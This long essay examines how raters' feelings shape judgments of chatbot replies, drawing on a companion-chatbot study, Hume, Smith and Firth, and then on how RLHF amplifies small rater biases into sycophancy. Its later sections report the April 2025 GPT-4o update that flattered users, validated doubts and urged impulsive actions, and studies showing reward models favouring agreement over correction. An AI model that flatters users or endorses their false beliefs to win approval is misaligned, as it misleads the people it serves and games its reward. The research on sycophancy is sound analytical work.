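The wording of a message doesn't always show what the person wants. The worker's message is phrased as a request for advice, but people also ask "should I just quit?" when they only want to complain about their day.

A small experiment gives some idea of how much a message reveals about its writer's feelings. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 American adults a companion chatbot called PAIR for 14 days. People described something that had happened to them and rated how they felt on nine-point scales, while the chatbot estimated the same feelings from the text alone. Its estimates correlated with their ratings at 0.67 for how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, but only 0.24 for how calm or worked up they were.

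So the chatbot could usually tell that someone was unhappy, but not how agitated they were. "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad," one participant said. In the worker's message, the level of agitation roughly separates someone who is venting from someone who has a resignation letter ready to send.

People's ratings of how well PAIR understood them were almost unrelated to how far off its estimates were, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.10. This may be partly because nearly all the ratings were high, so there was little variation for the errors to explain. Participants mostly said they felt understood because the chatbot asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before suggesting anything.

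### Wanting a listener on one day and a push on another

PAIR treated every conversation as a request for both comfort and advice. It asked about the event, offered comfort, and then moved towards a practical suggestion, usually within about ten turns. Participants completed 1,093 sessions and said in interviews afterwards that they had wanted quite different things from them.

One participant sometimes wanted only to hear that "it'll be okay". Another had moments when she wanted the chatbot to "push me a little". A third sometimes wanted only "something to listen to you", and at those moments found being offered solutions too much. A fourth preferred the conversation before the advice to the advice itself. Most of them described what they wanted only some of the time, so sorting people into those who want to be listened to and those who want advice would not have solved the problem.

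When participants gave PAIR a low mark for understanding, the app prompted them to correct it. Of 37 corrections that pointed to a fault in the system, 15 concerned the emotion, 8 the situation, 8 its memory of earlier conversations, and 6 the kind of support the person wanted. The last count is probably too low, because someone who felt understood but got unwanted advice would have given a high mark and never seen the prompt.

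The participants could also separate the two standards. One said, "Sometimes I did not really want to follow the suggestion ..." After each conversation, people rated how helpful it was, how feasible the suggestion was, and how willing they were to act on it. Average helpfulness rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while the other two ratings showed no reliable trend. A company that collected only the helpfulness rating would have seen an improvement without knowing whether people had become more willing to act on the suggestions.

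The experiment had no comparison group, and all the participants were between 18 and 33, so it can't establish that matching the kind of support to a person's wishes helps them. It is better evidence that those wishes change often enough that a guess based on last week's conversation could easily be wrong.

### Asking, or choosing a role beforehand

A chatbot could ask, "Do you want to talk about what happened, or work out what to do?" This takes only one turn and is often enough. But some people don't know what they want until they have talked for a while, and what they want may change ten minutes later. The answer also covers only the kind of reply the person wants. A worker who says "just listen" about the lost promotion may still plan to send the letter.

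Anderson and colleagues propose that the user choose a role for the chatbot. A *concierge* does what the user asks, a *collaborator* thinks the problem through with them, and a *coach* challenges them when it matters. A concierge would draft the worker's resignation letter. A collaborator might ask what the worker would live on in the meantime, and a coach would advise against sending the letter tonight and explain why. The company would describe in plain language what each role changes, including when the chatbot will disagree. The user could overrule the chatbot or switch roles at any time.

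An advantage of this scheme is that everyone knows which standard applies. If the worker has chosen a coach, a low mark for disagreeing means something different than it would for a concierge. Anderson and colleagues also want training to weight support, truthfulness and the user's independence differently depending on the role.

Several of PAIR's users asked only for a listener, and none of the three roles obviously suits that request. The right role can also change during a conversation. In the press reports of delusions, people mentioned lost sleep and growing distress, but the chatbot continued as an enthusiastic collaborator. Anderson and colleagues therefore want the chatbot to watch for such signs, slow down, and ask whether the user would like a different role. They argue for this scheme but don't test it.

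Some requests only become recognisable over time as calls for both comfort and advice. Anderson and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking a chatbot what a love interest's ambiguous messages mean. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer on any one evening, but after several weeks of it, the user has put off an honest look at the relationship. Raters judging each answer alone would not have marked it down for this. The chatbot could not have learned much about the problem from the user's words or the chosen role. It would need some record of the earlier conversations, and the user's permission to bring them up.

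### What developers have published

When users don't say whether they want comfort or advice, the model relies on its designers' choices. OpenAI sets out its choices in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which accompanied the 29 October 2026 revision, lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

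Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports definitions of three values that matter for mixed requests. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Supporting human agency means leaving people better able to understand their situation, make their own choices and carry them out. Care means taking account of how things stand for everyone affected, keeping to social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. Care in this sense sounds more like a professional's diligence than a friend's comfort.

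The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects to this part of the revision, in which OpenAI removed passages about kindness, cut back others about loving humanity, and described the change as retiring style guidance. He thinks loving humanity was never a matter of style. His complaint has some force in the worker's case, because C arguably meets the new definition of care almost as well as B does.

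The Spec is closer to B on pleasing the user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it should not treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made". This would allow a chatbot to tell the worker that the letter can wait, but not to quietly write a weaker letter than the worker asked for.

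Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company hopes Claude will have. It is written mainly to Claude and deliberately uses words that people normally use for each other, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". The document plays a large part in Claude's training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec.

A rule such as "mention the consequences, then leave the decision to the user" is easier for outsiders to check than an appeal to character. But an appeal to character may work better for the daughter whose mother died, because mentioning the consequences to her would be cruel. Both documents describe intentions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of them, as its own figures on relationship conversations suggest.

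### Whether it is paternalistic to add advice

Suppose the worker writes, "I don't want advice. Just tell me I'm right to go." An objector could argue that A is the only respectful reply, because the worker is an adult, knows about the rent, and has said what would help. On this view, a company that trains its chatbot to bring up the rent anyway is imposing its own idea of prudence on people who didn't ask for it.

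Anderson and colleagues take the concern about paternalism seriously, and answer that users should choose the role, see a short reason for any disagreement, and remain free to ignore it. They want companies to offer such a mode as an option alongside the ordinary chatbot. They concede that some paternalism remains, because a default setting or the name of a mode can still steer people. They also mention the practical risk that people who feel pushed will push back. For example, a worker might resign partly to spite the coach.

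*Flattery, Mood and Feeling in Human Ratings* draws comparisons with a parent who refuses a child sweets, a therapist who questions a client's story and a mentor who criticises a protégé's idea, but not all of them help its case. The parent is exactly what the objector is worried about. The mentor is a better model, because the protégé went looking for one and can stop listening.

The objection also treats the worker's two requests as one. The worker asks for comfort, which B provides in full, and for a statement that resigning tonight is right. Declining to make that statement doesn't override the worker, who can still send the letter. A friend who says "I can't tell you it's right, but I can see why you want to" also leaves the decision to the worker.

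It is harder to justify bringing up risks that the worker has asked not to discuss. PAIR's users found solutions overwhelming at times, and an unwanted warning can spoil the comfort that came with it. Whether to give one should depend on how soon the person might act and how hard the act would be to undo. Suppose 100 workers send this message, ten of them would resign before morning, and one sentence about waiting a week would stop three of the ten. Three people keep an income while they think, and the other 97 read a sentence that doesn't help them. That seems fair to most of us, though perhaps not to somebody who has heard the same sentence from everyone they know. The case for unrequested advice is much weaker for the man who wrote to a chatbot after his father's funeral, because he had no letter to send.

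Comfort can also be paternalistic. If the worker had sincerely asked whether to resign and received only sympathy, because the chatbot's designers thought upset people can't cope with facts, the designers would have made a decision for the worker without saying so.

One warning is usually enough. If the worker replies, "I know all that, I've got three months' savings, I just need someone to see how awful today was," then the risk is smaller than it looked and the worker has already weighed it. If the chatbot brings up the rent again, it tells the worker nothing new.

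## Which state of the rater should count

A worker who is furious about a lost promotion may give a reply five stars at midnight and two at breakfast. Both ratings can be sincere, so anyone who wants to know how good the reply was has to decide which one to trust. The breakfast rating seems more reliable in one way, because the worker has slept and calmed down. But the worker has also half forgotten how the evening felt, and the reply was partly meant for someone who felt that way.

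Under the schema for response-dependent qualities, a thing is good if suitable people would react to it in a certain way in conditions K. The schema doesn't specify K, so it doesn't settle which state of the rater should count. Philosophers have mostly required some kind of calm, though they disagree about how much a calm judge may feel.

### Hume's critic, Smith's spectator and Firth's observer

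In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume asks whose enjoyment shows which books are good, given that people enjoy such different ones. His answer is the shared verdict of good critics, who have good sense, delicate taste, practice, wide experience of other works and no prejudice. Even these critics can misjudge a work's beauty unless they have a suitable time and place, pay close attention and have "a perfect serenity of mind".

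Hume thinks a critic has to be serene to feel the pleasures of art, because they are so delicate that the slightest disturbance can upset them. He compares a disturbed critic to a man with a fever, who wouldn't trust his own palate to judge flavours. The critic also has to set aside any friendship or enmity with the author.

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), describes how we judge each other's grief and anger. He thinks we imagine ourselves in the other person's place and approve of the feeling if we find that we share it. But an onlooker always feels less than the sufferer, never quite forgetting that the misfortune is someone else's. Sufferers long for complete sympathy and can't have it, so they lower their feelings to a level that other people can share. Their feelings and the onlooker's still differ, but are in harmony.

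A person can also feel too little. Smith calls excessive grief or resentment "weakness and fury", but he is equally harsh about people who hardly react to their own misfortunes. *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* recommends that we judge our own conduct as a "fair and impartial spectator" would, who is calmer than the people involved but feels with them.

The American philosopher Roderick Firth left even less room for feeling. In the early 1950s, he proposed that a moral claim is a claim about how an ideal observer would react. According to *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018), this observer is omniscient, omnipercipient (able to picture every fact as vividly as if it were in view), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and otherwise human. Firth considered adding love and compassion but left them out. In a passage Campbell quotes, he grants that they may make someone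 a better person, but not a better judge. Whatever they contribute to judgment seems to come from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which the observer already has.

### The argument for calm

These philosophers don't set out one common argument, but the case for preferring calm raters could go like this:

1. A rating should depend only on the features of the response that matter to its quality.
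2. Strong feelings make ratings depend on other things as well.
3. A calm rater can notice every feature that matters.
4. So when a calm rater and an agitated one disagree, the calm rating should count.

The first premise is hard to deny, although people will disagree about which features matter. The second also has plenty of support. Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, defends feeling but acknowledges that anxiety can narrow attention and that shame can make a person hear a slight where there was none. Hume makes a similar point about envy and jealousy, which he thinks are worst in a small circle where people know the author.

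But calm causes mistakes too. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, observes that people in a serene mood are likely to feel less indignation at an offensive remark. If the remark really was offensive, their serenity has made them worse judges of it.

The third premise is the weakest. Firth makes it true by stipulating that his observer knows everything and can picture all of it. An annotator who reads two hundred conversations a day knows only what is on the screen and has time to picture very little of it. Compassion may make this annotator stop and imagine what the writer is going through. So a human rater may badly need compassion, even if Firth is right that an ideal observer doesn't.

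Rankin (2010) argues in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* that the ideal judge should be passionate, partly because this keeps moral decisions within human reach. Her other reason, that passion moves people to act, matters less here because a rater only has to give a mark.

### What a rater without feeling might miss

Johnston thinks feeling does more than help us pay attention. He thinks there are values we can't detect without it, such as the particular way a tune is charming or a remark is repellent. Someone who lacks the right feelings is "aspect-blind" to them.

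One of Johnston's examples is a gardener who imagines cherry laurels planted next to rhododendrons and is repelled by the garish clash. Somebody with no interest in gardens could picture the same shrubs just as accurately and see nothing wrong. Another example is a chess master, whose interest in winning directs attention to the weak points of a position. A master who stopped caring about chess might still see them for a while, but Johnston expects the ability to fade.

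He also describes target-shooters who wince and miss the first time they aim at an animal. To become hunters, they have to learn to ignore whatever made them wince. The hardened hunter is calmer than the beginner but, on this view, notices less. An annotator who has read a thousand unhappy messages may also be calm because they notice less.

Tappolet defends a related view, that emotions are a kind of perception. Like sight, they arise without our choosing them, usually respond to something around us, and can be right or wrong about it. They can also persist when we disagree with them, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we have measured them and found them the same. For example, a person walking down a street at night can judge that there is nothing to fear and still be afraid. Tappolet points out that in this case the fear may be right and the judgment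 wrong. If so, a rater who feels uneasy about a reply that passes every item on a checklist has some reason to read it again.

Tappolet accepts that feelings can be wrong, since we fear many harmless things and get angry with people who haven't offended us. She claims only that an emotion gives *prima facie* support to a judgment, meaning support that other evidence can defeat.

On Johnston's account, feelings also have to be directed at the right thing. He quotes the philosopher Martin Buber, who at eleven loved to stroke a particular horse. One day it struck Buber how much fun the stroking was, and he became conscious of his own hand. He kept stroking the horse, but he was now attending to his own pleasure instead of the animal. Similarly, a listener who says "I'm enjoying this" rather than "the cellist's tone is ravishing" is talking about themselves instead of the sound.

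Asking raters "How much did you enjoy this reply?" encourages them to do what Buber did. Even an honest answer describes the rater's enjoyment rather than the reply. If Johnston is right, a rater absorbed in the reply could judge it better than one attending to their own enjoyment, even if both feel the same amount of pleasure.

### Does a feeling supply a reason or ask for one?

Michael Brady (2016), in *Emotional Insight*, thinks the comparison with perception misdescribes what emotions do. In his view, an emotion prompts us to look for reasons that would justify a judgment about value, but is never enough by itself to justify one. A driver who sees a car in the next lane normally needs no further reason to believe it is there, whereas a walker who is afraid of a bull needs further reason to believe it is dangerous. The fear makes the walker look for that reason by holding attention on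 the bull until it is clear whether the animal is dangerous. Because emotions prompt this kind of search, they can leave us with a better understanding than perception usually gives.

In *Emotional Insight*, a review of Brady's book of the same name, Monteleone illustrates the point with a lion. Someone who has noticed its claws and teeth already has reason to think it dangerous, and their fear adds no further reason. Until they notice, the fear can stand in for reasons they haven't yet found.

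A rater who loves a reply should ask what is so good about it. The reply may have cleared up a tax rule that the rater had misunderstood for years, which is a reason for the high mark. But if the rater can find nothing except a compliment, they gave the high mark because they were pleased and had no other reason for it.

Tappolet replies that people are always admirable because of something else about them, such as their courage, so it makes sense to ask why we admire them. Being able to ask this doesn't show that admiration is uninformative. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* also responds to this objection, defending emotions as reasons.

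The dispute matters most when people can't put their reasons into words, as often happens with humour and creative writing. Both sides would tell a rater who finds a poem moving to read it again and look for the cause. They disagree about what to do if the rater still can't find one. Tappolet thinks the feeling is still some evidence that the poem is good, while Brady thinks it is at best a substitute for evidence. I don't think either has settled this, but a rater who is moved on both readings has at least ruled out a passing mood.

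Brady's account also seems to fit fear and anger better than pleasure. Someone frightened by a bull keeps looking at it, but a delighted reader may stop examining the text. Tappolet mentions research in which positive feelings widened attention instead of fixing it on one object. Some psychologists also think that a good mood signals that nothing needs checking.

Even a rater who looks for reasons may find bad ones. Monteleone gives the example of a dangerous driver who gets angry when somebody honks. The anger serves to shift the blame, and it holds the driver's attention only on whatever makes the other person look guilty. Brady accepts that emotions encourage this kind of bias and says we need good habits of attention to counteract it. A flattered rater who has to justify five stars will probably find some reason to give, even if it is a bad one.

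### Can an untroubled rater judge a letter of condolence?

A woman's brother has drowned. Her cousin writes that he is at peace now and that time heals everything. Her neighbour writes that the brother once spent a whole Sunday mending the neighbour's fence and wouldn't take any money. She adds that she will leave soup on the step on Thursday and that the woman needn't come to the door. An annotator who is in a good mood and has never met any of them has to judge which letter is more consoling.

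Smith gives a good reason to think that the annotator can do this. He says that we often approve of a joke even when we are too serious or distracted to laugh, because we know from experience that we usually laugh at jokes of that kind. Similarly, when we hear that a stranger in the street has just lost his father, we may feel almost nothing, but we approve of his grief because we know that we would sympathise if we took the time to picture his situation. The annotator could choose the neighbour's letter in the same way, from knowing what would console someone in the woman's place.

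But this knowledge depends on earlier feelings. An annotator who has never grieved, or been close to anyone who has, may simply prefer the cousin's smoother sentences. Smith observes that people who tell a friend about a misfortune cry more than before, and yet are relieved. An annotator who didn't expect this might take tears as a sign that a letter had failed, and mark down the better one. Smith also thinks the cruellest insult to unhappy people is to make light of their troubles, which "time heals everything" can do even if the cousin meant it kindly.

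The bereaved woman isn't a perfect judge either. In the first few days she may be too numb for any letter to help. Smith also suggests that sufferers want others to share their feelings completely, but that a friend's company calms them partly because the friend is less upset and they start to see their situation as the friend does. If so, a reply that matched her despair exactly might get her highest rating tonight but steady her less than the neighbour's letter would.

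Her rating is still the best evidence of whether a letter comforted her. To judge whether it would comfort other bereaved people, I would sooner trust someone who is calm now, provided they have grieved before and take the trouble to imagine her loss.

### Different conditions for different tasks

Hume's essay hints at an alternative to requiring one calm state for every task. He says a critic reading an old speech must take the position of its intended audience and allow for their opinions and even their prejudices. He also thinks we should judge each kind of writing by its purpose, which is to persuade in eloquence, to instruct in history and to please in poetry, so the right state for judging one kind may be wrong for another.

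The schema can allow for this by making both the reaction and the conditions depend on the task:

x is good for task t if and only if people suitable for t would react with Rₜ to x in conditions Kₜ.

For a tax question, Rₜ could be an accountant's judgment that the answer is correct, and Kₜ would include having enough time to check it and nothing to gain from the result. For a joke, Rₜ is amusement, and Kₜ includes being willing to laugh and not being the butt of the joke. The wary, methodical state that helps an accountant check deductions would keep a rater from finding most jokes funny.

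This also means we don't have to choose between the furious worker's two ratings. The midnight rating is better evidence of whether the reply acknowledged the hurt, and the breakfast rating of whether its advice was sound.

The danger is that anyone could defend a bad response by redescribing its task. A flatterer could say that the task was to please, which would make flattered people the right judges. An angry crowd's cheers are evidence that a speech can persuade an angry crowd, but not that the crowd was right to be persuaded. So the person who wrote the response shouldn't decide what it was for. If a student asks whether her essay is ready to hand in, she has set the task, which is to assess the essay rather than to please her.

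Even when the task is fixed, suitable people may react differently. Hume imagines a reader who loves Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Hume thinks none of these preferences is mistaken and no standard could rank them. We can learn from such a rating what suits readers like the rater, but there may be no further fact for the rater to be right or wrong about.

### When it pays to approve

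In a well-known philosophical example, a demon threatens to torture people unless you admire him. The threat gives you an excellent reason to admire him, if you can, even though he isn't admirable. Philosophers call this the *wrong kind of reason* because it concerns the good your admiration would do rather than the demon's own qualities.

The demon is a problem for any theory on which good things are those that we have reason to approve of, or would approve of in the right conditions. If the conditions include his threat, the theory implies that he is admirable. The problem also matters for Shoemaker's proposal that funny things are those that merit amusement. "Merits amusement" can't just mean that laughing would do some good, because laughing at a boss's dull joke can do some good without making the joke funny. Tappolet likewise insists that being admirable isn't the same as causing admiration,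 since people admire many things that don't deserve it.

Raters also have more ordinary wrong reasons to approve. A man who has spent £2,000 on a course will feel less foolish if he thinks it was excellent. The furious worker will sleep better believing that the reply's advice to resign was right. These benefits are real, but they come from approving and would be the same if the course were useless and the advice terrible.

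It is harder to tell which benefits count when the rater is comforted, because a consoling letter is partly meant to make someone feel better. A useful test is whether the comfort comes from the letter or from thinking well of it. If the story about the fence made the bereaved woman feel less alone, that counts in the letter's favour. But her comfort is weak evidence of how good the letter was if it comes only from believing that she has kind neighbours, which she would have believed whatever the letter said.

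This test is hard to apply in some cases. A patient who has faith in her therapist may work harder at the treatment and recover sooner, so her good opinion helps to make itself true. The benefits of her faith don't prove that the therapist was skilled all along. But inspiring such faith may be one of a good therapist's skills.

### Three checks on a feeling

Raters usually can't tell just by examining a feeling whether it has shown them something or misled them. They can ask what caused it, whether they would keep their rating if they knew the cause, and whether they still agree with the rating after the feeling passes. These checks are useful, but each sometimes gives the wrong answer.

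One test is whether a feature that matters to the task caused the feeling. This rules out pleasure from sunshine or a compliment when someone is rating a tax answer. But a feeling can pass the test and still not indicate quality. The homeowner was relieved by the surveyor's conclusion about the cracked kitchen wall, which mattered most to that task, but the same conclusion would have relieved him just as much if it had been false.

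The check can also reject good ratings. Wine and cheerful company have nothing to do with whether a joke is funny, but they may help cause a tense guest's amusement by relaxing the guest enough to get the joke. A better question is whether the feeling would have been different if the response had been worse in some way that matters. The guest may well pass this test, as long as the wine hasn't made everything seem funny, but the homeowner fails.

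One test of a rating is whether the rater would keep it after learning what caused it. In the experiments on misattribution, people who learned of an outside cause for their bad mood stopped letting it lower their ratings, so the test can expose a real error. It works less well for vain raters. If they learn that a compliment led them to give five stars, they may keep the rating because they believe the compliment and think it showed excellent judgment.

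A conscientious rater can make the opposite mistake. A teacher gives an essay a high mark, then learns that its author is a boy she has always been fond of. She worries that she recognised his style, so she takes off ten points. If the essay deserved the original mark, she has made the rating worse. She has a reason to reread the essay or ask a colleague to, but she can't work out the right mark from knowing who wrote it.

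Hume relies most on checking whether approval lasts once the feeling fades. He says fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular for a while but not permanently, whereas readers in Paris and London still admired Homer two thousand years after he pleased Athens. He also describes a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first but soon palls. Many flattering replies probably please raters in this way.

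But time can also make the distortion worse. The shop's flattering leaflet affected people's choice of coupon more after three days than it did straight away.

Good things can also lose their effect. Smith mentions books we have read so often that they no longer amuse us, though we still enjoy reading them to a friend who finds them new. A letter that helped a widower through the week of the funeral may seem sentimental to him five years later, but it was meant for that week, and he is no better informed now about what he needed then. Johnston's hunters are a darker example, because the feeling that faded may have been the accurate one.

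### Whether "normal" just means "right"

A sceptic could object that this reasoning is circular. We ignore the feverish man's palate because he gets flavours wrong, but we think he gets them wrong only because healthy people disagree with him. We trust the healthy people, in turn, because we call their condition normal. "Normal conditions" would then mean "whatever conditions give the right verdict", and the schema would tell us only that good things seem good to people who judge correctly.

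Hume himself raises much the same difficulty when he asks how anyone could tell a good critic from a pretender. He replies that this is a question of fact. People can dispute whether a critic is prejudiced or has a delicate taste, but they can produce evidence, as in any other dispute.

Hume's best illustration is a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key shows that both men have fine palates, which is a reason to trust them about the next cask, even if nobody empties it.

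Researchers can use the same method to test raters' states as well as the raters themselves. A researcher could hide mistakes in twenty answers and give them to two similar groups of raters, complimenting one group beforehand. If the calm raters found 16 mistakes on average and the flattered ones found 11, that would be good evidence that flattery makes people worse at checking answers. The researcher wouldn't need to know the right verdict on any other answer, or assume that calm raters are best, since they might do worse on some other task.

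We have reasons to prefer daylight to a red lamp when judging colours, even though we can't check those judgements against a separate fact, and the same is true of jokes. A red cloth and a white one can look alike under the lamp and different in daylight, so daylight lets us tell more things apart. We can establish this without first deciding which cloth is really red. Similarly, we learn more from an audience that laughs at some jokes and not others than from one drunk enough to laugh at everything. This isn't conclusive, because people can draw fine distinctions on silly grounds, such as laughing only at jokes about the next town.

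Firth also had to avoid circularity. If his ideal observer knew all the moral facts, the theory would define right and wrong by the reactions of someone who already knew what was right and wrong. A summary from the Swiss university EPFL notes that he therefore limited the observer's omniscience to nonmoral facts. Adding compassion to the observer may bring the problem back. According to Campbell, critics have called versions of the theory that do this circular, though Firth saw no logical mistake in it. The charge is fair if the only reason for adding compassion is that compassion is morally good. But a company might choose compassionate people to rate condolence letters because it believes they are better at predicting which letters bereaved people find comforting, a factual claim that could be false.

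Johnston raises a version of the objection about the reaction R instead of the conditions. On one view, beauty is a thing's tendency to strike people as beautiful in the right conditions. If "striking people as beautiful" means that they experience the thing's beauty, the definition is circular. If it means only that they have a certain pleasant sensation, calling a landscape beautiful is like saying that a certain tea gives people pleasant hallucinations. But if the tea has no effect on you, I conclude that it works on me and not on you, whereas if the landscape doesn't move you, I may think that you are missing something or that I was being sentimental.

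This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the schema to define beauty. Kawall describes the corresponding theory of ethics as the view that actions are right because an ideal observer would favour them, as opposed to the view that the observer is merely good at spotting right actions. People who collect ratings usually need only the more modest claim, that their raters are good at telling better replies from worse ones, whatever makes a reply better. Johnston could accept this, since he thinks that appropriate feelings reveal value. He also thinks that our first feelings should be tested by further experience and action.

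The reasoning is still partly circular, because evidence can't settle what a task is for. Somebody has to make the value judgment that a tax answer should be correct and that a condolence letter should console. The word "normal" still has meaning as long as people make these judgments before they see the ratings and then stick to them. It loses that meaning when a manager blames every low rating on the rater's bad mood and never asks what mood the satisfied raters were in.

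## How feelings in ratings affect trained models, and how to collect better ratings

If a company trains a chatbot on thousands of marks that are slightly too generous to flattering answers, the chatbot can end up far more flattering than the raters wanted, because training keeps pushing it towards whatever they marked up. By contrast, when a manager gives a flattering employee slightly too high a mark, most of the harm ends with that mark. The mathematics of how training amplifies flattery is fairly simple, but it is harder to establish what raters actually reward, and researchers disagree about it.

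### How a small lead grows

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who suspect that strain changes what raters prefer, consider two equally good replies. Unbiased raters would split 50–50 between them, but a bias moves the split to 53–47. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the favoured reply ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 higher, a gap few people would notice in a list of scores.

The next stage of training can turn that lead into a large change in behaviour. In the idealised version that theorists study, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight that depends on its reward r:

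new probability = original probability × e^(βr) / Z.

Z is the average weight, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. β measures how strongly training favours high scores, and it is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. A lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^1.2, or about 3.3, at β = 10, and by about 20 at β = 25.

Suppose a user states a false belief that the starting model would endorse 20% of the time and correct 80% of the time. If a three-percentage-point bias among raters gives endorsing replies a reward lead of 0.12, the trained model endorses the belief 45% of the time at β = 10 and 83% at β = 25.

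Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Let g be 1 for replies that endorse the user's belief and 0 for all others. Then:

change in the share of endorsing replies = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance is over the replies the starting model would give. It is positive if endorsing replies tend to have more weight than corrections, and negative if they tend to have less. In the example, endorsing replies have a reward of 0.12 and so a weight of 3.32, while corrections have a reward of 0 and a weight of 1. With only two kinds of reply, the covariance is the product of their shares times the difference in weight, 0.2 × 0.8 × (3.32 − 1) ≈ 0.37. Z is 0.2 × 3.32 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 1.46. Dividing the covariance by Z gives a change of about 0.25, which raises endorsement from 20% to 45%.

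The sign of the covariance determines the direction of the drift, but the size of the drift also depends on how close the starting model was to endorsing the belief half the time. With the same lead and β, a model that starts out endorsing the belief only 1% of the time ends up endorsing it about 3% of the time.

When training is gentle, the average rewards of the two groups are enough to predict which group's share will grow. Stronger training gives outliers more influence. Suppose all corrections score 1, nine in ten endorsing replies score 0.8, and the tenth is so charming that it scores 2. Endorsing replies then average only 0.92, and gentle training (β = 0.5) slightly lowers their share, from 20% to 19.7%. At β = 5, the charming replies dominate and the share rises to 79%, although a developer who had checked only the averages would have expected less sycophancy.

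Whether endorsing replies or corrections get the higher average reward depends on comparisons between the two, and strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Raters might prefer the endorsing reply by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, where the endorsement is absurd. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, corrections would still have the higher average reward.

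The theorem also applies to features of replies other than sycophancy. Instead of endorsement, g could mark replies that contain a compliment, a kind opening sentence or a correct date, and training will make any of these more common if they go with higher reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions with added pressure from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's answer and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. Correcting replies had the higher average score on most prompts, but endorsing replies did on roughly 30 to 40%. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, this increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsing replies had the higher average and reduced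 it on the others.

The formula assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the invented percentages above show how growth works and are not forecasts for any real chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered its users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". It might well have given reply A to the worker who wanted to resign that night.

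The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably made the shift worse.

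Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test that tracked sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the model.

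By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier in the same week, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

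The trial with users was a poor check for this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same approval that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would probably pass. The testers' unease turned out to be better evidence than the trial, although it was also only a feeling and they apparently couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

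It is less clear how much of the damage came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a comparison between the update and a version trained without those ratings. It also said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its main remedies were to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

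### Do raters prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives early evidence that human raters favor replies that agree with the user. The study used 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used these features to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that a reply would be chosen. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

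In another test, a user stated a misconception, and crowdworkers chose between a persuasive reply that agreed and a helpful one that explained the error. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher almost half the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

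Sharma and colleagues also found that training increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was already there before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences can't be the whole explanation.

A user's beliefs are often correct, and a good reply should then agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore checked whether agreement with the user was deserved. They analysed HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote on replies from different models) and Community Alignment (which collects choices from people in five countries). A language model labelled the merit of each user's claim and scored every reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

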